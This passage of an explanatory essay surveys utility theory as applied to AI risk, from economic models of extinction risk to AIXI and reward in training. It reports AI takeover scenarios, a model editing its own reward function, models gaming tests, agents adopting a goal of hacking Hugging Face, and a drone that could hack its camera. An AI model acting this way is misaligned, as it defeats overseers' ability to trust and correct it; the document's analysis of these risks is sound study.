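These figures apply to a choice between taking the AI now and never taking it. Jones points out that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, a view that would justify more caution.

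### Spending to reduce the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

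The best amount to spend also depends on whether the spending works. In his baseline case there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people already alive. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

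Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% on average, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

He uses γ = 2 throughout, but the curve matters much less here. Solving his equation again with his other baseline figures unchanged gives about 18% of GDP for log utility and 14% for γ = 3. The difference is small because he sets the value of the life that people stand to lose directly, at $10 million, and the planner only has to compare today's consumption with slightly less. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner had to value consumption at many times its present level, where the curves are far apart and we can't tell from anyone's choices which one is right.

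### Takeover scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the risk into four steps. Their title refers to a slang term for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The steps are:

1. AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans arrives (probability p₁).
2. It takes over the most important decisions (p₂).
3. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃).
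4. If its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and it does not correct them (p₄).

Disaster can follow from the third step or the fourth, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities were 50%, for example, p(doom) would be about 19%.

In their model, both the planner and the AI have utility functions. The AI maximises a discounted sum of utility subject to the economy's resources. In the simplest bad case, its utility depends on some good that people do not need, such as paperclips, so it leaves nothing for human consumption and everyone dies. In another, its utility function includes most of what people consume but omits something essential, such as fresh water. Since providing water uses resources and adds nothing to the AI's utility, the AI provides as little as possible. The AI could also value something lethal to humans, ignore side effects of growth that build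 up slowly, or stop working after people have come to depend on it.

In the 2025 version of the paper, the planner with γ = 2 should accept a one-off extinction risk only if it is below about 1 in 100,000, assuming growth of 30% a year under AI and a discount rate of 3%. With log utility and the same growth and discounting, she would accept an immediate risk of about 45%.

Even the log planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is compatible with accepting a 45% risk, because the 45% comes from comparing risky AI with no AI, while the 87.5% comes from comparing risky AI with safe AI. Safe AI would make people so rich that an eighth of their consumption would still be enormous.

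The 1 in 100,000 figure is several thousand times lower than Jones's 4.9% for the same γ. Most of the gap comes from where each paper sets the level of consumption at which being alive is no better than being dead. Jones adjusts ū for each curve so that a year of life is always worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner set that level at a fixed minimum, which doesn't change with γ. Their 2025 figures imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times this minimum. A year of life is then worth about 11 years' consumption with log utility, not far from Jones's six, but about 47,000 years' consumption with γ = 2.

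On that second curve, people already have all but 1/47,000 of the utility they could get from a year of life, so AI can add almost nothing. If present consumption were seven times the minimum instead, a year of life would be worth six years' consumption, and the acceptable risk would rise from 0.001% to about 8%. The 0.001% figure depends on an extraordinarily high value of life as well as on a high γ.

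Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1 because most estimates from individual behaviour are in that range. But they warn that in CRRA utility γ also determines how willing people are to move consumption between different times, and that it is not obvious how this relates to their willingness to risk extinction. They also expect the decision to be made by a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be much less cautious than the public. They suggest that a γ of 1 or less partly represents that situation.

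### Whether economists treat AI as an agent

Some writers on AI risk think economists go wrong before they choose a utility curve. Economics traditionally divides the inputs to production into labour, which means people, and capital, which includes machines. An economist who classes AI as capital may think of it as something like an injection-moulding machine, which nobody expects to seize power. The critics have in mind systems that could found companies, do research and learn new skills without human direction. Such systems would resemble workers in many ways and might have aims of their own.

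The critics also think that ordinary ideas about markets would not hold for such systems. A growing workforce need not lower wages, because more people also find more things worth doing, while manufactured goods tend to get cheaper as firms make more of them. A system that was both a worker and a product could keep finding new work while its cost kept falling, so its price might never settle. The critics' most serious complaint is that, although economics courses show that a selfish agent does better by trading than by living in isolation, a sufficiently powerful agent might do better still by killing people and taking their property.

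Some economists accept this criticism. Defenders of the profession answer that supply and demand can balance at each moment while both grow quickly, and that shortages of chips and electricity could slow the growth. They also say that economists leave out takeovers because they do not expect AI to be capable of them. In Growiec and Prettner's scheme, that is a disagreement about p₁ and p₂. Growiec and Prettner place Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a small to moderate rise in growth on the branch where p₁ does not happen. The critics do not object to such a forecast if the economist states it openly, but they think many economists have never considered the alternative.

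That complaint does not apply to the economists discussed here. Growiec and Prettner replace labour and capital with hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Human thought and AI both count as software, so AI can take over the work of managers and generals as well as factory workers. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's two worst cases. In one, a superintelligent "alien" wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. In the other, someone who wants to kill everyone has a weapon such as an engineered virus.

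Jones's equations, however, represent both cases only as a probability of extinction, and he notes that the same framework could apply to asteroids. Whether an AI would have aims of its own affects his results only by changing that probability, which he has to take from elsewhere. Growiec and Prettner work out what an AI with a given utility function would do to people, but they assume that the AI has a utility function, and the chance that its goals are bad is still an input to their model.

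## When utils are treated as a quantity

Jones could compare people's utility across different futures because he had chosen a scale, with death at zero and the same curve for everyone. Rationalists often write about amounts of utility without stating such choices. They are a community, centred on the web forum LessWrong, that uses probability and decision theory to try to reason better, and many of them write about the risks of AI. They call a unit of utility a "util" or "utilon", and write about gaining, buying and trading utilons.

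### Buying utilons

In *Purchase fuzzies and utilons separately* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, advises an imaginary new billionaire to buy three things separately with her charitable giving. To feel good, she can give $10,000 to a poor student who is about to drop out of college. To impress her friends, she can give $100,000 to a fashionable prize. She should then find the charity that offers "the greatest expected utilons per dollar", and spend at least twenty times as much there as she spent on feeling good.

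Yudkowsky adds that the billionaire will first need "some common scheme for converting outcomes to utilons". Suppose that $1 million would prevent 200 deaths at one charity or cure 1,000 people of blindness at another. If preventing a death is worth four cures, the 200 prevented deaths are worth 800 cures, so the second charity does more good. If it is worth six, they are worth 1,200 cures, so the first does more good. She has to choose this exchange rate on other grounds, because talking about utilons does not settle it. Once she has chosen it, she can rank the charities by what they achieve per dollar, and the size of her utilons will not change the ranking.

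The LessWrong Wiki also defines the util carefully, as an "abstract arbitrary measure" that has a concrete value only once a utility function has determined the agent's preferences. Even then, those preferences don't determine the zero point or the unit. A common unit is still convenient for bookkeeping, since ranking twenty budget items by comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons, while rating each item in utilons takes only twenty ratings.

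### Why doubling a utility has no fixed meaning

The woman choosing a holiday had utilities of 0 for a week at home, 0.7 for the mountains and 1 for the sea. On another scale that represents the same preferences, they were 20, 55 and 70. Suppose a travel agent promises her a holiday with twice the utility of the mountains. On the first scale, the new holiday has a utility of 1.4. On the second scale, it has a utility of 110, which converts to (110 − 20)/50 = 1.8 on the first scale.

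These are different holidays. She would give up a guaranteed week by the sea for a 60% chance of the one at 1.8, with a week at home otherwise, because 0.6 × 1.8 is more than 1. She would refuse the same chance of the one at 1.4. On a third scale, which subtracts 1 from each of the original numbers, the mountains have a utility of −0.3. Doubling that gives −0.6, so the holiday with "twice the utility" is worse than the mountains.

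Adding two utilities causes the same problem, but averaging them does not:

| Operation | Result on the 0–0.7–1 scale | Result on the 20–55–70 scale, converted to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Double the mountains | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Add home and the mountains | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Average home and the sea | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is the expected utility of a coin toss between home and the sea. It comes out the same because the weights, ½ and ½, add up to 1. If the weights added up to anything else, the result would depend on where the scale has its zero.

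Differences in utility do add up. On every scale, the difference from home to the mountains plus the difference from the mountains to the sea equals the difference from home to the sea. A person therefore only needs to choose a unit to say that she gained three utils. To say that an outcome has a utility of three utils, she also needs to choose a zero point.

### Better names and chosen units

A LessWrong contributor once proposed saying "degrees utility" instead of "utils". People know that it makes no sense to add today's temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit to yesterday's, and the contributor hoped the new name would remind them that adding utilities makes no sense either.

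Other members objected to the phrase "degrees utility". One found it clumsy and did not want LessWrong to drift further from the vocabulary of academic decision theory. Another pointed out that nobody says "degrees temperature", because a degree belongs to a particular scale, such as Fahrenheit, and "degrees utility" does not name one. A third worried about two-player games. If one player gets 54 degrees of utility and the other gets 34, the name suggests that the first is better off, but the numbers do not support that comparison.

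The contributor replied that "utils" had all these faults and also made utility sound like an amount of stuff. Bare numbers might be safer than either name, because readers would see that the unit was missing and be careful. Another option was to write "50 + C utils", with C as an unknown constant, as in calculus. Someone else argued that people who add utils nearly always mean differences, which can be added. The contributor agreed about differences but had often seen people add the utilities themselves.

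A reference outcome can define the unit of utility, which a name alone cannot do. *Pinpointing Utility*, a 2013 LessWrong post, describes how to choose one. A person picks a starting point, such as a normal day, and a familiar improvement to serve as the unit, such as a tasty sandwich. She might then find that a day as a whale would be 500 sandwiches better than a normal day.

This statement means that she is indifferent between a sandwich for certain and a 1/500 chance of the whale day. Suppose that she is also indifferent between a sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of rain. Sun is then worth 1/0.3, or about 3.3, sandwiches. If she satisfies the vNM axioms, she must be indifferent between sun for certain and a 1/150 chance of the whale day, because 3.3/500 is about 1/150.

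Her unit can't be used to compare her desires with anyone else's. A man who barely likes sandwiches might say that the whale day would be 5,000 sandwiches better than a normal day. That would not mean he wants to be a whale ten times as much as she does, because a sandwich may matter less to him.

Some members of the community have also tried to distinguish the things people call a utility function. It can be an account of what someone ultimately values, or a rough table of how much everyday things matter to her. It can describe her present preferences, or the ones she would have after more thought. A rough table might give 5 for gaining a dollar, 10 for seeing a relative smile and −30 for an average headache. These numbers measure changes from what would have happened otherwise, so their ratios are meaningful. Avoiding a headache is worth about six dollars to her, whatever the size of the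 unit. But the table is not a list of her ultimate values, since she presumably wants the dollar only for what it buys.

### Adding harms across people

In October 2007 Yudkowsky published *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a puzzle about whether it is worse for one person to be horribly tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high. In the puzzle, the specks have no further effects, such as car crashes.

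Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse. In a later essay, *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, he accepts that two separate harms of the same kind to different people are "exactly twice as bad as one". If that is right, and a speck does any harm at all, enough specks do more harm than fifty years of torture. He rejects some other claims that people associate with utilitarianism, such as the claim that virtuous actions always maximise expected utility under some utility function.

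The problem with doubling a utility does not refute him, because a harm is a difference between how things go with the speck and how they would have gone without it, and ratios of differences are the same on every scale. But his view needs a premise about how harms to different people combine, which the vNM axioms do not contain.

For example, suppose a woman gives the torture a badness of 2 and gives n specks a badness of n/(n + 1 billion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. She prefers any number of specks to the torture, and she can satisfy all the vNM axioms. She still treats the torture as only finitely bad. She would rather take a 40% chance of it, with an expected badness of 0.8, than accept specks in 10 billion eyes, which have a badness of about 0.91.

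Yudkowsky does argue against treating serious harms as infinitely worse than trivial ones. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with an example about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law forbids them to harm people. If the first law had absolute priority, the other two would never affect what a robot did, because some tiny risk of harm would always decide the matter. This argument does not apply to the woman, because she trades specks off against small chances of torture.

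He has another argument that does apply to her. He thinks the value of saving one life should not depend on how many other people are alive on the far side of the universe. For the woman, the badness of one more speck depends heavily on how many strangers already have one. Once 10 billion people do, another speck adds less than 1% of the badness that the first one added. She has to explain why a speck in one person's eye should matter less because people in other galaxies have specks too.

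Yudkowsky also cites evidence that people's feelings track numbers poorly. In one experiment, people gave far more to treat a single sick child than to treat a group of eight, although the target sum was the same. This is a good reason to distrust a gut feeling about trillions of specks, but it does not show that we should correct the feeling by adding up the harms.

The argument that is hardest to rebut does not use addition. Yudkowsky compares one person tortured for fifty years with a googol people (1 followed by 100 zeros) each tortured for one second less than that. Almost everyone thinks the second outcome is worse. He then repeatedly makes the pain slightly milder and multiplies the number of people by another googol, until the pain is no worse than a dust speck. If every step makes things worse and the ranking has no loops, the specks are worse than the torture.

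Anyone who prefers the specks must therefore reject at least one step and accept that, at that step, making the pain very slightly milder is worth spreading it to a googol times as many people. That is hard to believe, but many people find it just as hard to believe that they should choose the torture.

The dispute continues. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends Yudkowsky's answer. A commenter objected that suffering exists only within a mind, so a trillion specks in a trillion eyes never combine into one great pain. This is true, but the pains of a million torture victims don't combine either, and nearly everyone thinks a million tortures are worse than one. Anyone who makes the objection needs another explanation of why numbers matter in that case.

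### Harsanyi's theorem and its critics

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to justify adding people's utilities. It concerns an observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of a fixed group of people, and it has three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms.
2. The observer's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If everyone in the group is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

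It follows that the observer ranks lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of the people's vNM utilities,

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference. If the observer also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects, all the weights are positive.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose again that either the woman or her brother must stay at home so that the other can go to the sea, and that both have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1. An observer who gives them equal weight does not mind who goes. If someone rewrites the brother's utilities as 0, 700 and 1,000 and divides his weight by 1,000, the observer's preferences stay the same. Another observer could give the brother twice his sister's weight on the original scale, and would then always send him. This observer would also satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions.

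Harsanyi thought people could make the missing comparison by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. This may be a sensible way to compare two people, but the observer has to add that judgement to the theorem.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a different criticism, pointing out that a person's vNM utility represents her preferences over lotteries and may not measure how well off she is. For the woman who dislikes leaving her holiday to chance, the mountains had a vNM utility of 0.7 but scored only 0.5 on a scale of pleasure.

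Suppose her brother is just like her, and a planner can either send both of them to the mountains or send one to the sea and keep the other at home. Both plans give a total pleasure of 1 (0.5 + 0.5 and 1 + 0), so a classical utilitarian, who wants as much total pleasure as possible, would be indifferent. Harsanyi's observer, who adds their vNM utilities with equal weights, prefers the mountains by 1.4 to 1. An observer can therefore satisfy every assumption of the theorem without being a classical utilitarian.

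A defender of Harsanyi can reply that there may be no such scale of pleasure. If the facts determine only which outcomes are better or worse for a person, her preferences over gambles could be what turns that ranking into a quantity. An amount of welfare would then be an amount of vNM utility, and the example would fail. But the defender would still have to explain why someone's caution about gambles should affect how much her holiday counts compared with another person's.

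Someone who believes that pleasure really comes in amounts could define a util as, say, one minute of a particular pleasure. Feeling nothing would be a natural zero, and "twice as good" would have a clear meaning. But she would need a separate argument about risk to show that a 50% chance of two utils is exactly as good as one util for certain.

### Doubling the world or losing it

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure follower of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who judged actions by the total happiness they produce. Cowen suggested that people with this view should not spend much on extending lives, because having more children is cheaper. "We can grow utils more easily than save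 them," he said, and Bankman-Fried agreed.

Cowen then asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, meaning that only its expected amount matters. Bankman-Fried said yes and added that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

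Bankman-Fried doubted that a second Earth in the same universe would double the value, since people from the first might eventually have settled it anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know that the odds were real. But he was willing to consider the pure hypothetical, and he did not refuse the bet. Cowen objected that repeated play would almost certainly end in nothing, and compared it to the St. Petersburg paradox, a coin-tossing game whose expected prize is infinite although hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied that repeated play might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

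Each round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or 22% higher than at the start. The chance that anything remains is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. The average is higher only because there are 1,024 Earths in that case.

Let w be the value of the world, with w = 1 at present and w = 0 if everything disappears. Whether to play the first round depends on how utility rises with w:

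| Utility function | Refuse | Play one round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (linear) | 1 | 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 | Play |
| log w | 0 | minus infinity | Refuse |
| w/(1 + w) (bounded) | 0.5 | 0.51 × 2/3 = 0.34 | Refuse |

With linear utility, playing one more round is always better than stopping, however many rounds the player has already won, so there is no best time to stop. But if she never stops, she is certain to lose everything.

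Log utility assigns no finite number to losing everything, so an agent who maximises it refuses even the smallest chance of total loss, whatever the prize. This violates the continuity axiom. The technical problem disappears if the player keeps something after losing. If a millionth of the world's value remains, the game has an expected log utility of about −6.4, and she still refuses. She would play only if losing left her with more than about 49% of what she had.

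A player with the bounded function would still accept some bets that risk everything. She refuses to do so for a doubling because the function's upper limit is 1 and the present world already has a utility of 0.5. She would accept the same odds if winning multiplied the world's value by more than fifty. Her answer also depends on the world's present value. If that were 0.01 instead of 1, she would accept Cowen's original bet and, if she won, accept it once more before stopping.

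*On expected utility, part 2* uses a choice about saving lives to make a serious case for sometimes accepting gambles that will probably fail. Suppose a woman can save one person for certain, but would rather toss a coin and save five people on heads. If she could save five for certain, she would rather toss a coin to save fifteen. Now someone offers her both tosses together. She saves fifteen people if both land heads, but has a 75% chance of saving nobody. If she would accept each toss when it came, she has little reason to refuse the pair at the start.

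By the same reasoning, anyone who would accept every round of Cowen's game should accept ten rounds in advance. But someone who tosses a coin for fifteen lives need not toss one for the world. Fifteen lives are a tiny fraction of eight billion, and over that range even the log and bounded curves are almost straight. A person with either curve would accept both tosses and still refuse Cowen's game.

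The size of the stake matters in ordinary trading too. Cowen's game requires the player to stake everything every time, but a trader who splits her money into a thousand equal parts and bets each part separately at 51 to 49 has about a 73% chance of coming out ahead and practically no chance of losing everything.

*Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) returned to the exchange after a judge had sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud and described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". The judge also said that Bankman-Fried had used customers' money without any right to, which would have been wrong whatever the right attitude to risk.

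Harsanyi's theorem covers a fixed group of people, so it does not determine whether to take the bet, since a second Earth would be full of new people. If the prize were instead a better life for the people already here, and each of them would refuse to accept a 49% chance of death to get it, Harsanyi's observer would have to refuse too. Bankman-Fried's answer depends on counting the new people's happiness as a gain large enough to balance the deaths of everyone alive.

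The vNM axioms do not help his case either. Linear and bounded utility both satisfy them, and so does log utility when losing leaves something behind. He could define the world's value as its vNM utility, with extinction at zero, and then any agent who satisfies the axioms would accept a 51% chance of doubling it. But an agent with the bounded function would deny that a second Earth doubles the value in that sense, because under her function it raises the world's utility by a third.

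## What it takes for a machine to compute expected utility

A machine uses expected utility as a literal decision rule if it has a stored utility function, a model that gives the probability of each outcome after each action, and a search that finds the action with the highest expected utility.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes such an agent mathematically. It cannot see the true state of the world, so it keeps probabilities for the possible states and revises them by Bayes' rule after each observation. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing the next action from everything the agent has observed and done so far. The model gives each complete course of events, τ, a probability Q_π(τ) under each policy. The agent then picks the policy with the highest value of

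Σ Q_π(τ) × u(τ),

where the sum runs over every possible course of events.

### A drone with two routes

Suppose a drone has to deliver a pizza to a house across a lake. It can fly straight over the water or fly around the lake. Its program stores a utility of 1 for a pizza that arrives on time, 0.6 for a late one and 0 for a lost one. According to its model, a straight flight arrives on time in calm air and loses the pizza in a strong wind, while the long route always arrives late. The program starts with a 30% probability of strong wind.

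| Action | Expected utility at first | After a high wind reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fly straight | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 | 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0 = 0.37 |
| Go round | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At first the drone should fly straight. Then its sensor gives a high reading, which in the model has a probability of 80% in strong wind and 20% in calm air. By Bayes' rule, the probability of strong wind rises from 30% to (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%, so the drone goes round.

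A second drone might follow the rule "go round if the sensor reads high". It would make the same flights, and the same utility function would fit them. But only the first drone stores a utility for a late pizza, so an engineer could tell the two apart by changing that number from 0.6 to 0.3. The first drone would then fly straight even after a high reading, because 0.37 is more than 0.3.

### How the cost grows

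The drone's decision takes a few multiplications, but longer plans take far more computation. With ten possible actions at each of twelve steps, there are a trillion possible sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about 12 days. A thirteenth step would raise that to almost four months. If each action could also turn out in two ways, each twelve-step sequence would have 4,096 possible results, for a total of about four quadrillion.

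Keeping exact probabilities also takes a lot of computation. If the agent is unsure about 40 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a trillion possible states of the world, and Bayes' rule requires a sum over all of them. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of this picture of an agent. Even a machine a million times faster could look only six steps further ahead in the same time.

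Some problems have a structure that makes most of this work unnecessary. Suppose a warehouse program must choose one of ten order sizes each month for a year. It can hold between 0 and 99 boxes, and its utility is the sum of the monthly profits. Only the present stock matters for the future, so the program can first work out the best order for each of the 100 stock levels in the last month. It then uses those results to do the same for the month before, and so on. This method, called dynamic programming, evaluates 100 × 10 × 12 = 12,000 combinations of stock, order and month instead of a trillion sequences. It needs much more computation if the program must also keep track of past events or many things besides the stock.

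Economists also build the cost of computing into the theory. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, presents a formula in which a machine maximises

(1 − β) × expected utility − β × D.

Here D measures how far the machine's probabilities of choosing each action move from what they were before it started thinking, and β sets how heavily the formula penalises that change. Suppose the first drone, after its high reading, starts with an even chance of taking either route. Under the formula, it goes round only 56% of the time if β is 0.5, but 99% of the time if β is 0.05.

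A program that applied this formula literally would save no effort, because it would have to calculate the penalty as well as the expected utilities. The formula makes more sense as an as-if model of a machine with limited resources. Naudé cites a study that used a model of this kind to predict, with over 94% accuracy, how well 200 image-recognition networks would classify pictures. As with people, a model can fit the networks' behaviour well without describing how they work.

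Active inference, a design from neuroscience, instead saves computation by having the agent consider only a simple family of possible beliefs and adopt the one closest to the exact answer. The agent's goal is a probability distribution over the observations it should receive. For example, a creature whose goal is a body temperature of 37°C would put on a coat when cold. The logarithm of each observation's goal probability acts as its utility. But the agent also values learning about the world for its own sake, which Levine describes as a substitute for long-range planning that needs less computation. It may therefore give up some utility for information that could not change its decision, which an expected utility maximiser would never do.

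### Searching within a game

A chess program can come close to a literal maximiser because the rules give it an exact model of what each move does. But if each player had 30 legal moves at every turn, there would be more than 500 quadrillion sequences of twelve moves. The program therefore stops searching after some number of moves and scores each position it has reached, for example with an estimated chance of winning. It then picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well.

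The program maximises this estimate, which can be wrong. If the scoring function overrates capturing a queen, a deeper search may find more ways to capture a queen but lose the game. The only outcomes the program considers are board positions. Its scoring function gives no value to its electricity supply or anything else outside the game, and its model contains no moves that could affect them.

### AIXI, an ideal with no limit on computing

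Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent that could learn to act in any environment. It considers every environment that a broad class of programs can describe. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI revises these weights as it gains experience and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward.

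In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced the total reward with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, partly for safety. An agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose, so Wyeth and Hutter wanted an agent whose goal a designer could specify.

Some utility functions leave such an agent with no optimal policy. Suppose it can press a button once, and pressing it at step t has a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that once a history is long enough, whatever follows can make only a negligible difference to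 its utility. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

No program can compute that policy exactly. Under favourable conditions, a program can produce estimates of a policy's value that rise towards the true value, but it cannot compute how far below it they still are. If the current estimates for two policies are 0.6 and 0.5, the second policy may still have the higher true value.

AIXI also has to deal with hypotheses that stop making predictions, since no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action pays 1 at every step. Another has a 50% chance each time of ending the sequence, and pays 2 if the sequence continues. The first payment is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. If the end of the sequence means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3.

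A gap in the predictions could instead mean that the agent has no idea what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter consider a cautious rule that assumes the worst continuation. The smallest reward in this example is 1, so the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. Under this rule, the risky action is worth 4/3, and the agent should take it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for treating a gap in the predictions as death, so even if an agent has unlimited computing power, its designer must decide what its predictions mean.

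### What reward does in training

Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward scores the system's actions. The reward resembles a utility function, but its role is to change how likely the system is to take each action. Suppose a robot can put a can in a bin or leave it, and its policy consists of one preference number for each action. Both numbers start at 0, which gives each action a 50% chance. The robot happens to use the bin and receives a reward of 1. A simple training rule then raises the number for using the bin to 0.5 and lowers the other to −0.5. The chance that the robot uses the bin next time is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%.

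If the engineers switch off the reward after enough training, the robot will keep using the bin. Its policy has no stored reward, no model of consequences and no search. A large neural network could develop all three, but getting a high reward in training does not prove that it has.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that trained agents will generally not pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. A more capable robot might work out that it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason for it to do so if training had never strengthened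 computations aimed at the button. A robot that cared about tidying might even avoid the button, because pressing it could change the robot so that it no longer tidied.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot is rewarded exactly when it reaches a bin, and the bin is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching bins and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for spreading genes but did not produce people whose main aim is to spread them.

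Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that these proofs do not apply to real agents because they require far too much exploration. A robot that tried every action, for example, would soon destroy itself.

One reader replied that trained policies probably do not purely optimise anything, but doubted that they would depart from reward in the particular ways Turner described, since training searches for policies that get a lot of reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is right about agents that plan by predicting the reward of each option. Turner accepts that AIXI is a reward maximiser, and in 2023 he added a note that his essay was about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of consequences.

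Other replies try to remove the ambiguity in "target". One suggestion is to distinguish what the training algorithm optimises from what the resulting policy optimises. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's two claims but would state them more narrowly. *Two notions of a goal* points out that a system whose training has ended only chooses actions, while one that keeps learning, as people do, also changes in response to feedback. Reward could therefore keep shaping the second kind of system's aims after release.

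Turner's essay left language models for later analysis, and they weaken one part of his case. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gradually led a model towards editing its own reward function, but it did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Models far more often exploit badly designed tasks, for example by writing code that returns the answers a test expects. This earns reward, but a model whose only goal was to pass the test would do the same.

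Naudé describes simulated agents that learned how much to save. Those that learned in a poor environment saved badly in a rich one, and vice versa. They had learned rules that worked well only in the conditions of their training, whereas an explicit maximiser with an accurate model of its new circumstances would have recalculated how much to save.

A system can also adopt a goal after training. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Levine says another AI agent gave them the goal. He thinks a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

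### Whether a maximiser would tamper with its inputs

A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, said that people were confusing two kinds of utility. Economists use one kind to predict what people do, not very accurately. The other is a mathematical function inside a program, which takes a description of the world as its input. The commenter said that this function refers to real things only if people read that meaning into it, so a capable enough program that maximised it would tamper with the function's inputs, which is a form of what AI researchers call wireheading.

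The distinction is sound and close to the one between an as-if model and a literal decision rule. Whether tampering follows depends on what the utility function scores. Suppose a drone can either try to deliver a pizza, with a 95% chance of success, or hack its own camera so that the camera always reports a delivery. The drone's utility function gives 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise.

| What the function scores | Deliver | Hack the camera | Choice |
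|---|---|---|---|
| What the camera will report | 0.95 | 1 | Hack |
| Where the model predicts the pizza will be | 0.95 | 0 | Deliver |

In the second row, the program predicts that the pizza will still be in the kitchen after the hack, so it gives that outcome a 0, whatever the camera will report. This works only if the model distinguishes a delivered pizza from a false report of one. If the model always infers a delivery when the camera reports one, it will predict a delivery after the hack too, and the program will choose the hack. The commenter was therefore right that the function's link to a real pizza depends on something outside the function, but wrong that maximising the function must lead to tampering.

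In Levine's mathematical framework, utility can depend on the hidden state of the world, including where the pizza is, whereas in Wyeth and Hutter's it depends on the history of actions and observations. Two worlds that produce the same history therefore get the same utility. A designer could give low utility to histories in which the agent hacks its camera, but would have to recognise the hack from the actions and observations alone.

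The commenter also suspected that the economists' kind of maximiser might be logically impossible for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, but gave no proof. The warehouse program maximises exactly within a limited model, so an impossibility proof would have to concern utility over the whole world.

### Machina economicus and its limits

In its entry *Utility*, last edited in 2015, the AI alignment website Arbital reserved the word as a technical term for a goal held by an artificial agent. The agent must assign probabilities to the consequences of its actions and quantify how much better one outcome is than another. It can then weigh a large chance of a small gain against a small chance of a large loss.

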